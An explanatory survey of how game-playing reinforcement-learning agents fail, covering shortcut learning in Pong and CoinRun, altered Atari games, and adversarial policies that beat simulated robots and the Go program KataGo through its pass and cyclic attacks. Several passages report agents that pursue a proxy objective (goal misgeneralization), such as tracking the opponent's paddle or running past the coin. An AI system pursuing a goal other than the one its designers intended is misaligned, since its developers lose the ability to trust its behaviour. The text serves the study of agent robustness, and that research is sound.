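Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which wins from the starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. On a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, a champion needs to know only how to open the game and then keep to familiar positions, while an expert must be able to work out the parity of a hundred heaps. The rating of their seven-heap program against its own earlier versions kept rising for about 420 rounds, even though its networks were hardly better than guessing across the board's positions. A program's self-play rating can therefore rise without the program understanding much about the game. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the paper, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws,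 research shows*.

A neural network can represent the winning rule for a small Nim board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were compiled directly from the known strategy, without training. It plays with three heaps of up to seven counters, and it never lost from any of the 448 winning positions in an exhaustive check. So any difficulty on boards that small lies in finding the right weights by training.

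*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves a stricter limit for a restricted class of networks on boards of unlimited size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, a size that grows only moderately with the board, and weights and thresholds from a fixed, coarse range. The proof uses positions with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one counter or none. The only winning move takes both counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters is even, and takes one counter from it if the number is odd. A network that always finds the winning move must therefore compute parity, which networks in this class can't do on boards of every size. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, so the proof doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps.

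Riis also found that the game is easier to learn when the network sees the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left the opponent with heaps of 3, 5 and 6, where every column is even. The opponent reduces the 5 to 4, which flips only the ones column. The player can flip it back by reducing the 3 to 2, without counting the columns across the whole board. With 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network that saw both positions learned to reply this way, while one that saw only the current position did poorly.

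This helps only a player who has already left the opponent in a losing position. Riis also trained the networks on examples labelled with the correct answers, and left open whether self-play would discover the rule.

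## Controlled tests on altered video games

Zhou and Riis's Nim program rose in rating although it had learned little about the game. Researchers can use video games to test directly whether other agents have the same problem. They train an agent on the ordinary version of a game until it plays well, change one thing, and measure how well it plays the changed version without further training (zero-shot transfer). They also ask people to play both versions.

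Human players serve as the control. Faster enemies make a game harder for everyone, so a lower score against them is weak evidence that an agent is brittle. If people do as well as before but the agent's score drops sharply, the game did not get harder, and the agent must have relied on something the change removed. The clearest cases are changes that make the game easier, since an agent that understood the game should do better.

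### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The computer opponent in the Atari version moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. An agent deciding where to put its own paddle can therefore watch the ball or watch the opponent, and in the training games it gets nearly the same answer from both. If b is the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent's paddle, and f a rule that turns a height into a move, then

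e ≈ b, so f(e) ≈ f(b)

Both rules earn about the same reward. Training adjusts the policy only through the reward, so it does not favour the rule a person would call correct.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained on Pong learn to follow the opponent's paddle. Nobody had noticed this, although Pong was one of the most heavily used games in the field. Such a habit is hard to see in an ordinary network, which turns pixels into a move through millions of unlabelled numbers. The researchers built agents called SCoBots, whose intermediate steps people can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, works out relations between them, such as the distance from its paddle to the ball, and chooses its move from those relations. The researchers found the problem by reading these steps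 and fixed it by removing the opponent from the information the agent could use.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. An agent learns a superficial pattern that correlates with success in training, and fails when the pattern breaks. *HackAtari* (2024) equates this with goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. The Pong agent controls its paddle well, but uses that control to stay level with the opponent. If the opponent stops following the ball, the agent starts to miss, even though the opponent is now easier to beat.

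### Early tests on Breakout, Atari modes and CoinRun

Researchers had been altering games for some years before anyone explained the Pong result. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time, on the ordinary version of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then tested it on versions with the same physics but a different layout. One had a wall in the middle, and another moved the target bricks around. A3C did badly, which did not surprise them, because the policy it had learned for the ordinary layout no longer applied.

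Their own program, the Schema Network, learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and used them to plan. It beat A3C on every altered version. The scoring favored A3C in one respect, since its figures average the best two of five training attempts, while the Schema Network's average all five. But A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DeepMind's DQN had on each Atari game, so the result is weak evidence about agents trained at large scale.

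Many original Atari cartridges had several modes that players chose with a console switch. The modes changed things like the speed of traffic or the behavior of enemies. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on one mode and tested it on others. The modes are a good test because game designers made them for human players, so the researchers can't be accused of choosing changes to make DQN fail.

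DQN overspecialized to the game mode it had trained on. Two techniques from other kinds of machine learning helped it learn more general features: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large parameters like the one in AlphaGo Zero's training formula. With some further training, those features also gave it a considerable head start on a similar mode. A network can therefore learn features that are useful in a changed game and still play that game badly at first.

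The mildest change is a new level of the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well agents handle new levels. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so researchers can choose how many levels to train an agent on and then test it on levels it has never seen.

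In OpenAI's CoinRun game, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable with 16,000. OpenAI's follow-up, Procgen, generated levels for 16 different games, and in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many of the games, a larger training set also raised the agents' scores on the training levels, probably because memorizing levels stops working when there are too many of them. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains agents on 500 CoinRun levels and treats an agent with an unlimited supply of levels as the ideal.

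Even an unlimited supply of levels can't prepare an agent for changes to something that is the same in every level. The problem seen in Pong also arises in CoinRun, a game designed to test generalization. The coin always lies at the far right, so reaching the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to random places after training. Their agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

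### Making Atari games easier

The first release of HackAtari had 50 variations on 16 Atari games. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) has more than 224. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's 128-byte working memory while the game runs. To stop a car, for instance, it keeps resetting the number that stores the car's position.

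Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 17 games. Most earlier studies had made the games harder, which makes people play worse too, so their study concentrated on making them easier. The agents varied in learning algorithm and network design, and all had trained only on the original games. For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited 128 people to play.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. One variation stops all the cars. Another parks them at the edge, so the chicken can walk straight across. In Frostbite, where the player normally must time each jump between drifting ice floes, a variation holds the ice still.

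The agents' scores fell sharply and systematically on simplified versions of their games, but people's did not. An agent that had learned to cross a busy road could fail to cross one where all the cars had stopped. This is probably partly because stationary traffic produces images unlike any the agent saw in training, so its training did not determine how the network should respond to them. People know from experience outside the game that a parked car is harmless.

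IMPALA, a DeepMind algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, still had an average score above the human level on the altered games, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games. This was possible because it started so far ahead. An agent that scores ten times what a person does can lose 60% of its score and still have four times the person's. IMPALA's losses in most of the games show that its skill depended on details of the originals, which is not apparent from the average alone.

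SCoBots lost only about 20%. They don't work from pixels, so visual changes affect them less, and they base their choices on relations between objects, which often stay the same after the change. The 20% figure applies only to SCoBots, not to all agents that receive a list of objects.

The study's title is stronger than its experiment can support. The tests measure how trained agents respond when they first encounter a change, and people bring to the same test the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues studied. But the comparison does measure whether an agent keeps its skill when the situation changes in a way that any person would find trivial, which matters to someone deciding whether to put it to work. The study is a preprint, and the project's website (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) lists it as presented at two workshops.

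### The 2026 follow-ups

HackAtari can alter only what the console keeps in its memory. It can stop monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can edit the rules directly. They can move the ladders, swap the pictures, or turn a bonus into a penalty.

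The team trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell under most of the changes, including simplifications and purely visual changes, and rarely rose. The results come from three training runs per game with one algorithm, so they extend the earlier finding to more kinds of change but not to more kinds of agent.

*JAXtari* also describes brittleness that doesn't come from deliberate changes. Its games are meant to be faithful copies of the originals, and agents learn both versions at about the same pace. But the researchers don't expect an agent trained on an original to be able to play the copy, because small differences in the programming or the random numbers are enough to prevent it. People who had played one version would probably not notice they were playing the other.

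The team's main caveat, which applies to this whole line of research, is that a lower score doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the original game if the modification changed the goal or the best strategy. If a bonus becomes a penalty, an agent that still collects it is doing what training rewarded, and a person who hadn't been told would also collect it at least once. The researchers recommend reporting changes to the pictures, physics, rewards and difficulty separately. Stopping the cars or the ice doesn't raise this problem, because the goal stays the same and the way to reach it is simpler.

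If agents fail because they learn from pixels, giving them objects should help. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found that it depends on how the agent receives the objects' positions. Most object-based agents get each position as coordinates on the screen. In Asterix, the player moves between platforms to collect things such as cauldrons. If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5), the right move is to go right. If the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9), the right move is the same, but the input is completely different, and the agent has to learn the response again. Subtracting the player's position removes the difference:

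(1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5)

(3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5)

Derstroff and colleagues trained two agents with the same network on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames each, about 185 hours of play. One received screen coordinates and the other, called ORBiT, received positions and speeds relative to the player. They then measured how much of its score each agent kept on the HackAtari variations:

score kept = (altered − minimum) / (original − minimum)

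In Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, an agent that falls from 20 to −10 keeps 11/41, or 27%.

| Agent's input | Score on the original games (typical person = 1) | Lost on the altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in screen coordinates | 0.54 | 30% |
| Objects, relative to the player (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% |

An agent that learned from pixels with Proximal Policy Optimization scored 0.69 on the original games, so giving an agent objects in screen coordinates worked worse than giving it pixels.

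Losing only 4% is a striking improvement, but much of it came from human design. The researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the agent didn't have to find them on the screen, and they chose which object to measure from. An agent that receives only relative positions responds identically when the whole scene shifts, whatever it has learned, because its input doesn't change. Other failures can remain. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is still on the list of objects, so the agent can still use it as a shortcut. In a separate game of tag, though, ORBiT coped when the number of distracting objects differed from those it had met in training.

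Much of this evidence comes from one group in Darmstadt, which built the SCoBots, the altered games and ORBiT. This is less worrying because results from Alberta on Atari modes and from OpenAI on CoinRun also suggest that agents are not robust.

### Varying the training games

Another remedy is to change the game during training, so that the agent can't rely on details that differ from one game to the next. OpenAI did this with its first Dota 2 agent, which preceded OpenAI Five. In March 2017 the agent beat scripted bots but struggled against people, presumably because both sides played alike in self-play and it had seen only a narrow range of situations. OpenAI began to randomly vary units' health, speed and starting level, during training only, and the agent started to beat people.

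Later, one test player was consistently beating OpenAI's one-against-one bot, but he began to lose after OpenAI increased the random variation. This is encouraging, but it is more an anecdote than an experiment, since OpenAI gave no scores and the bot may have got more practice in the meantime. Still, the reasoning is sound. If an enemy sometimes has twice its usual health, an agent can't memorize how many hits will kill it, and does better by watching how the fight is going.

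OpenAI Five's training kept these variations and added another. At the start of each training game, OpenAI randomly assigned every hero to some of the map's three lanes and, until a randomly chosen time, penalized it for leaving them. This forced the team into formations that it would not have tried on its own. Berner and colleagues believe training games must be sufficiently varied for the agent to cope with the range of strategies that human opponents use.

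OpenAI chose each of these variations by hand, and all of them left the game recognisably the same. They prepared the agent for unusual games of Dota 2 with its 17 heroes, but it still needed surgery and more training when Valve changed the rules.

*JAXtari* makes training on altered Atari games fast enough for researchers to use many versions at once. A run of 100 million steps takes under an hour on one GPU when the agent learns from pixels, and under 17 minutes when it learns from lists of objects. Researchers have not yet shown how much training on many versions reduces failures on versions left out of training.

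### XLand

DeepMind tried to vary almost everything about the tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generates each task by combining a game, a world and sometimes other players. The game sets the goals, such as getting near a certain object or keeping it away from an opponent, and the world sets the terrain. Games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative.

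The final agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps. They could then earn some reward in nearly all of the generated tasks that DeepMind had kept out of training, with no further practice. This is a much lower bar than playing well. Still, none of the champions of 2016 to 2019 could do anything like this. TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) described the advances as impressive, but also as a reminder of how far such systems were from general intelligence.

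An agent that doesn't learn from repeated attempts at a task is still limited, however many tasks it has practised. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind trained to learn during play. Its world, XLand 2.0, adds production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, touching a black ball to a purple cube might turn them into a yellow pyramid. Some or all of these rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them.

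AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not. Training therefore rewards experimenting in the early trials, since what the agent finds out helps it earn reward in the later ones. At test time the network's parameters stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its memory of what it has just tried. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because trial and error over many tasks produces a policy that itself learns by trial and error.

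AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. Greater scale, in the form of a larger network, a longer memory and a richer supply of training tasks, made it better at handling novelty. DeepMind achieved this by changing what the agent practised as well as how much. OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agent for winning one game, while AdA could do well in XLand 2.0 only by working out each new game quickly.

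AdA's new tasks come from the same generator as its old ones, with the same physics, kinds of objects, form of goals and agent body. A hidden rule in XLand is new to AdA in the way that an unseen level is new to a CoinRun agent, though XLand's range of possible tasks is far larger. AdA's training does not prepare it for Frostbite. Measurements of how quickly it adapts also leave out billions of steps of earlier practice.

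## Adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs

DeepMind tested its XLand agents on tasks from a generator that did not single out the ones an agent was worst at. An opponent in a competitive game, however, can study how an agent plays and steer towards positions it handles badly. An agent's average-case performance (its results against its usual opponents) can therefore be a poor guide to its worst-case performance (its results against the opponent that suits it least). The matches of 2016 to 2019 mostly measured average-case performance.

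### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is the strategy that scores highest against that policy, even if it does badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, which loses every time to someone who always plays scissors.

Exploitability measures how much a best response gains:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

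Here π is the policy under attack, σ is an opposing strategy, and u(σ, π) is the average score of σ against π. The maximum is over every possible σ, and v is the score the attacking side would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper then averages

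0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

No other strategy does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and someone who plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Nobody can compute this number for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. But any one opponent provides a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well as that opponent. If the players swap colours between games, v is 0 in Go too, and an opponent who wins a fraction w of the games proves that exploitability is at least

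w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The bound is useful only when w is above one half. Beating a thousand challengers does not show that a program's exploitability is low, because another challenger might find a best response.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of non-transitive play, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rating systems such as Elo give each player a single number and predict that the player with the higher number will usually win, so they cannot represent such a cycle.

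### Why self-play should remove weaknesses, and why it may not

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal form of self-play eliminates exploitability. The player keeps a record of every move it has made and always plays the best response to that record. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record is all rock, the player switches to paper, and once the record contains enough paper, it switches to scissors. It never stops switching, but each move's share of the record approaches a third. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses at random in those proportions.

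Mathematicians call this procedure fictitious play and have proved that, in any finite game of this kind, the record approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. At equilibrium, the opponent's best response earns exactly v, so exploitability is zero.

Laboratories use a much rougher method, changing the current policy slightly in a direction that helps instead of calculating a best response at each step. Training can therefore settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change brings an improvement although a completely different strategy would win. Small steps are unlikely to find a plan that works only when all its parts are in place, because an incomplete version brings no reward.

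Self-play also offers a narrow range of practice opponents. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It could only face strategies that some version of the same network had already adopted. In positions that self-play never reaches, a program's moves depend on how its network happens to generalize.

### The public's attempt on OpenAI Five

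In April 2019, OpenAI Five played four days of public games meant to show whether creative opponents could consistently exploit it. It won about 99% of them, even excluding games that opponents abandoned, and its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams that entered. This is good evidence about the average case, but the games were a brief search for a best response. The average team played 2.3 games, which left hardly any time to find a weakness and practise using it. Exploitability depends on how often the most successful team would have won by repeating its best plan, and an average over three thousand teams hides that. Some of the 29 teams must have won more than once, but ordinary skill could explain this as well as an exploit could.

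### Robots that won by lying down

A program can search for a weakness far more persistently than a team of people can. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained programs solely to beat one particular agent. They called that agent the victim and its opponent the adversary.

The victim's policy stays fixed, which makes the adversary's task much simpler. From the adversary's side, the victim becomes part of the machinery of the game, like gravity or the walls:

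next state = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π_v(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the adversary's action, b is the victim's action, π_v is the victim's policy, and T is the rule that determines the next state. Since π_v never changes, the adversary faces a one-player problem that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. Gleave and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, with a reward only for winning. Their adversary could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to the victim's parameters.

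The victims were simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

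To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing that input with a fixed, typical value. The table gives the percentage of games the runner won.

| Runner | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 53% | 14% |
| Blindfolded | 22% | 99% |

Seeing its opponent helped the runner against an ordinary blocker but hurt it badly against the adversary. So the adversary won by putting its body into positions that made the runner's network produce bad movements, rather than by getting in the way. Neither runner did better against both blockers, and neither blocker did better against both runners, so the results in the table are non-transitive and ranking the four by skill would be meaningless.

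Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had found particular postures that worked, and strangeness alone was not enough. Its success varied from victim to victim. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries with four-legged bodies did much worse still. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim's network received fewer numbers describing such an opponent's body (15 rather than 24), so the adversary had fewer ways to interfere with it.

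Retraining a victim against its adversary helped until the researchers trained a new adversary. There was still reason to hope that a Go program would be more robust than these two-legged robots, because it chooses from a few hundred separate moves and can look ahead before each one. The robots could fall because of a small error in one movement, and nobody had claimed that they were superhuman.

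### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues tested this hope in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They argue that research on games has often judged agents by their results in ordinary play, which doesn't measure their robustness. Their method trains an opponent much as AlphaZero trains itself, except that the tree search uses the victim's own policy to choose the victim's moves.

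The victim was a private copy of AlphaZero that played Go. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy chose moves directly from its network, and 65% when it ran 800 search simulations per move. The 65% win rate means the copy's exploitability was at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is unclear whether this victim was stronger than the best human players, because it had never played a person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues) estimates its strength from chains of results against other programs. One chain put it around the top 300 players in the world, and another put it slightly above Lee Sedol.

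### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that its best network at the time played like a weak professional without search, was superhuman with 128 visits per move, and was far beyond any person with 4,096 visits. They froze this network, so it learned nothing from the games it lost.

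The researchers looked for an adversary that could beat KataGo but would lose to people, even though KataGo beats people. Training a better Go program to beat KataGo would not have revealed a weakness. The researchers also tracked how much computing the adversary needed in training and during games.

The adversary began as a random network that was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. A random network is more likely to find odd strategies, while a copy of KataGo would probably have become a stronger ordinary player. The adversary played all its training games against the frozen KataGo and learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

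The main innovation was a search that drew KataGo's replies at random, according to the move probabilities given by KataGo's own network. In ordinary self-play, a program's search assumes that the opponent will reply as the program itself would, so it avoids traps that a good player would see and punish. Suppose a move wins the game unless the opponent finds one saving reply that a good player would always find. An ordinary search rates the move as worthless, but if KataGo's network gives the saving reply only a 2% probability, the move wins 98 times in 100 against KataGo. The adversary's search could therefore discover moves that are bad in general but excellent against this one opponent.

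This forecast of KataGo's moves was imperfect when KataGo was also searching, since search sometimes corrects the network's first choice. Simulating KataGo's whole search at each of its turns gave better predictions but multiplied the computation by the number of visits, so the researchers trained the adversaries with the faster method.

An adversary that started as a random network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn slowly. KataGo's developers publish its networks from every stage of training, so Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak one and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. The adversary also learned from its losses because, like KataGo, it was trained to predict which player would own each point at the end of the game.

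### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited how a game of Go ends. The game stops when both players pass in a row, and they then count their territory. People first agree which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could certainly capture them if play continued, and remove them from the board. Computer programs commonly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave out this step. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

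Imagine that White has surrounded a hundred empty points and that a single black stone is stranded among them. Two human players would remove the stone and give White the area. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, White gets nothing for it until White has actually captured the stone. (The version in these experiments does clear away stray stones, but only from areas that the owner could never lose, even by passing on every turn.)

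The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo surrounded nearly everything and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo's large areas did not count because of the scattered stones. Without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

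The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Without search, an earlier KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game even to a script that made random legal moves.

The pass attack's win rate fell to 15% with as few as 8 visits of search per move by KataGo, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search more accurately, its win rate at 8 visits rose to 88%, but at 16 visits it was only 8%. The pass attack is therefore evidence about KataGo's raw network, not the full program.

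### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. This left the program about as strong as before, and the pass attack lost every game against it. They trained a new adversary against this version, starting from KataGo's earliest small networks. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network, they repeatedly increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

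The new adversary's attack depends on the rule of capture. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, which removes all its stones from the board. A large group with few liberties is in danger, but its owner can usually rescue it by connecting it to a safe group or capturing some of the surrounding stones.

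The attack has three stages, which usually take up most of the game:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in one part of the board, where it looks hopeless. KataGo surrounds it, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly places its own stones around the outside of the ring, while KataGo takes territory elsewhere.
3. When the ring can no longer escape, the adversary fills its remaining liberties and captures it. The ring is so large that its loss decides the game.

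In one game that a Go expert among the researchers analysed, the adversary's opening moves were so poor that KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. For more than a hundred moves after that, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that the expert thought a person with a few months' experience might find. At move 189 it became too late, though the two programs played another 109 moves.

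The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Not allowed to pass early | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Not allowed to pass early | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Ordinary | 50 | 72% |

Banning the program from passing early creates a weakness of its own, because in some positions whoever moves first in an area loses stones there, and the right choice is to pass. In tests, the adversary won slightly more often against the ordinary version, which can pass freely, so its success didn't depend on the ban.

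Winning 97.3% of games proves an exploitability of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because with that much search KataGo needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer and was examining about 17,000 times as many positions as its opponent.

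Extra search helped KataGo. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600. The adversary's training partly offset this benefit. Against KataGo with less search, the last chance to save the ring came on average about six moves before its capture. Against KataGo with ten million visits, it came about eight moves before, so the program had to look further ahead to notice the danger. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

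### KataGo's forecasts during the games

In most of these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate then dropped sharply, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In the example game, the drop came long after the game was lost.

Wang and colleagues measured the size of the error with a standard formula:

loss = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to the actual result)

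A program's log loss is 0.69 if it gives itself a 50% chance of winning and then loses the game, and 4.6 if it gives itself 99%. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's log loss stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game, and came close to that level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The adversary's own forecasts were less extreme and changed gradually, so a network can judge these positions better than KataGo did.

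The false forecast also makes the attack easier. A player who is far ahead has little reason to answer every threat, and the expert who studied the games suspected that KataGo ignored several of the encircling moves because it looked so strong in that part of the board. KataGo's own forecast would have given an observer no warning. The error comes from how the network judges groups that form a loop, which were rare in its training games.

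### Beginners, other programs and a human imitator

Fourteen per cent of KataGo's training computing, the cost of the cyclic adversary, is less modest than it sounds. It comes to 2,223 GPU-days, more than four times what an early version of KataGo needed to overtake the strongest public programs of 2019. An attacker with that budget could have trained a superhuman Go player. (Most of the money went on KataGo's own searches late in the training, and the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version of the adversary, which had used 7.6% of the computing, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.)

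The adversary's results against people, rather than its low training compute, show that it was exploiting a weakness. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and won overwhelmingly against the pass adversary. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

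The adversary was at some disadvantage against people, because its search still modeled their replies as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions of people's moves would have changed much, since the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. As the pass adversary trained against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%.

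This completes a very large cycle in which KataGo beats the best professionals, professionals beat beginners, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, which would have made self-play safe at KataGo's level. The adversary is a counterexample, although it doesn't contradict their argument as applied to the opponents that strong players normally meet.

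To test whether the weakness was specific to KataGo, the researchers played the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents. An earlier ELF network had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary otherwise played at a beginner's level, about 17 kyu, and a player that weak would not be expected to win any games without some special advantage.

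People were much better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo set up by other people. He also beat it after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones, which it placed on the board before his first move. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone head start would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

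Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The adversary had therefore found a plan that a person can understand and adapt to different opponents, not just an exact sequence of moves that upsets one network. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practiced against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

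### Objections to the experiment

Some Go players objected that the pass attack only exploits a technicality, since KataGo had won those games by the conventions people use, and a person might well have passed in the same position. One version of the objection is that KataGo passed because its developers had taught it to play in a human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make it play this way, and that KataGo had trained on the rules they used. Those rules were at least as common in its training games as any others. KataGo's developer estimated their share at between a few per cent and 20%, depending on which details one counts.

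The reply is correct, since KataGo lost under rules it knew, but the objection still limits what the pass attack proves about Go, because human players wouldn't accept the result. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary actually captures the stones.

Another objection is that the adversary could consult KataGo's network on any position and played it a million times, while an ordinary opponent can do neither. Wang and colleagues call this access "gray-box", since the attacker can run the network but not read its parameters. They argue that anyone who can run a copy of a program has the same access, whether the program is open-source or a commercial one installed at home. A company could keep its program on its own servers and limit the number of games, which would make direct training against it impractical. But Pelrine beat programs whose networks he could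 not access, using what he learned from games against an open one.

KataGo was frozen during the attack, so it could not learn from its losses and fell for the same trick again and again. A person who lost a huge ring of stones would watch for the trick in the next game. A frozen victim is still realistic, even if the test may seem unfair, as Gleave and colleagues had already argued for their robots. Companies normally test a system and then stop training it before release. In safety-critical uses they do so deliberately, because further learning could introduce faults that nobody has tested for.

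Learning between games is only part of the human advantage. Beginners defeated the adversary without having seen its trick before, because the danger to a surrounded group is visible on the board. A frozen program also cannot limit the damage once someone finds the trick. KataGo's developers began to address this in December 2022 by adding cyclic positions to its training, but new adversaries beat the retrained networks too, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

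## Why the Go weakness persists and what defences achieved

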